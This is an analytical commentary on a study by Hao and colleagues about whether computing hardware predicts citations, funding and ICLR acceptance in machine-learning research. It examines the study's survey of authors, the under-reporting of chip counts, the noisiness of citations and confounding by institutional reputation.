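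A language model searched the papers and found the number of graphics chips in only 16.5% of them. To check the search, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers between September and December 2024. They paid $20 per response and recruited through university email lists and social media, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. People who read the 312 papers found chip counts in 172 of them, while the language model found counts in only 116.

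For the 140 papers with both published and surveyed chip counts, 46% of authors had used more chips than they reported, and 15% had used fewer. Some respondents said the extra chips ran experiments they left out of the paper. Published figures therefore tend to understate the compute behind a result, as they do in the vision data.

Chip counts had only a modest correlation with citations. The correlation was stronger when Hao and colleagues measured hardware by its calculating speed, which gives a modern chip more weight than an old one. Institutions with more computing capacity tended to publish papers with more citations, though some with little compute also published highly cited work. Neither measure accounts for how long the chips ran, so a team that used eight chips for a day can score the same as one that used them for a month.

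Citations are also a noisy measure of progress. Papers in the sample had a mean of 40 citations but a median of 8, so a few famous papers can dominate an average. Hao and colleagues counted citations up to March 2025, when some papers were three years old and others only a few months old, and they describe no adjustment for age. Researchers also cite a model because they used it or because it is well known, so a large company that releases a popular model may collect thousands of citations without having discovered a better method.

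The evidence linking greater compute to national funding is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The results mainly describe who paid for the research. Among papers that named the type of funder, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money. Hao and colleagues also compared the number of funded papers with national income per person and found no consistent relationship. Neither result tests whether better-funded projects used more compute.

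Hao and colleagues also claim that more compute makes publication at a leading conference more likely. Of the eight conferences, only ICLR published its rejected papers, so this claim rests on ICLR data alone. Accepted ICLR papers used more hardware on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Hao and colleagues had also removed 123 rejected or withdrawn papers that later appeared at other conferences in their sample. This probably removed some of the best rejected papers and, if compute does help, widened the gap. One CSET respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. That may well happen, but the ICLR data show no large effect of compute on acceptance.

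Hao and colleagues measure team size. The median paper had five authors, and survey respondents reported a median of four people who had really contributed. Accepted ICLR papers had more hardware and slightly larger teams on average. But the study doesn't measure skill or estimate the effect of compute among teams of the same size. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that institutional resources, reputation and professional networks probably influence the results.

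Reputation affects this study and the vision study in opposite ways, because both rely on citations. In the vision study, Besiroglu and colleagues used citations to measure skill, so a famous name can make a team look more skilled than it is. Citations were the outcome for Hao and colleagues, and if famous institutions own more chips, their fame can make compute look more productive than it is.
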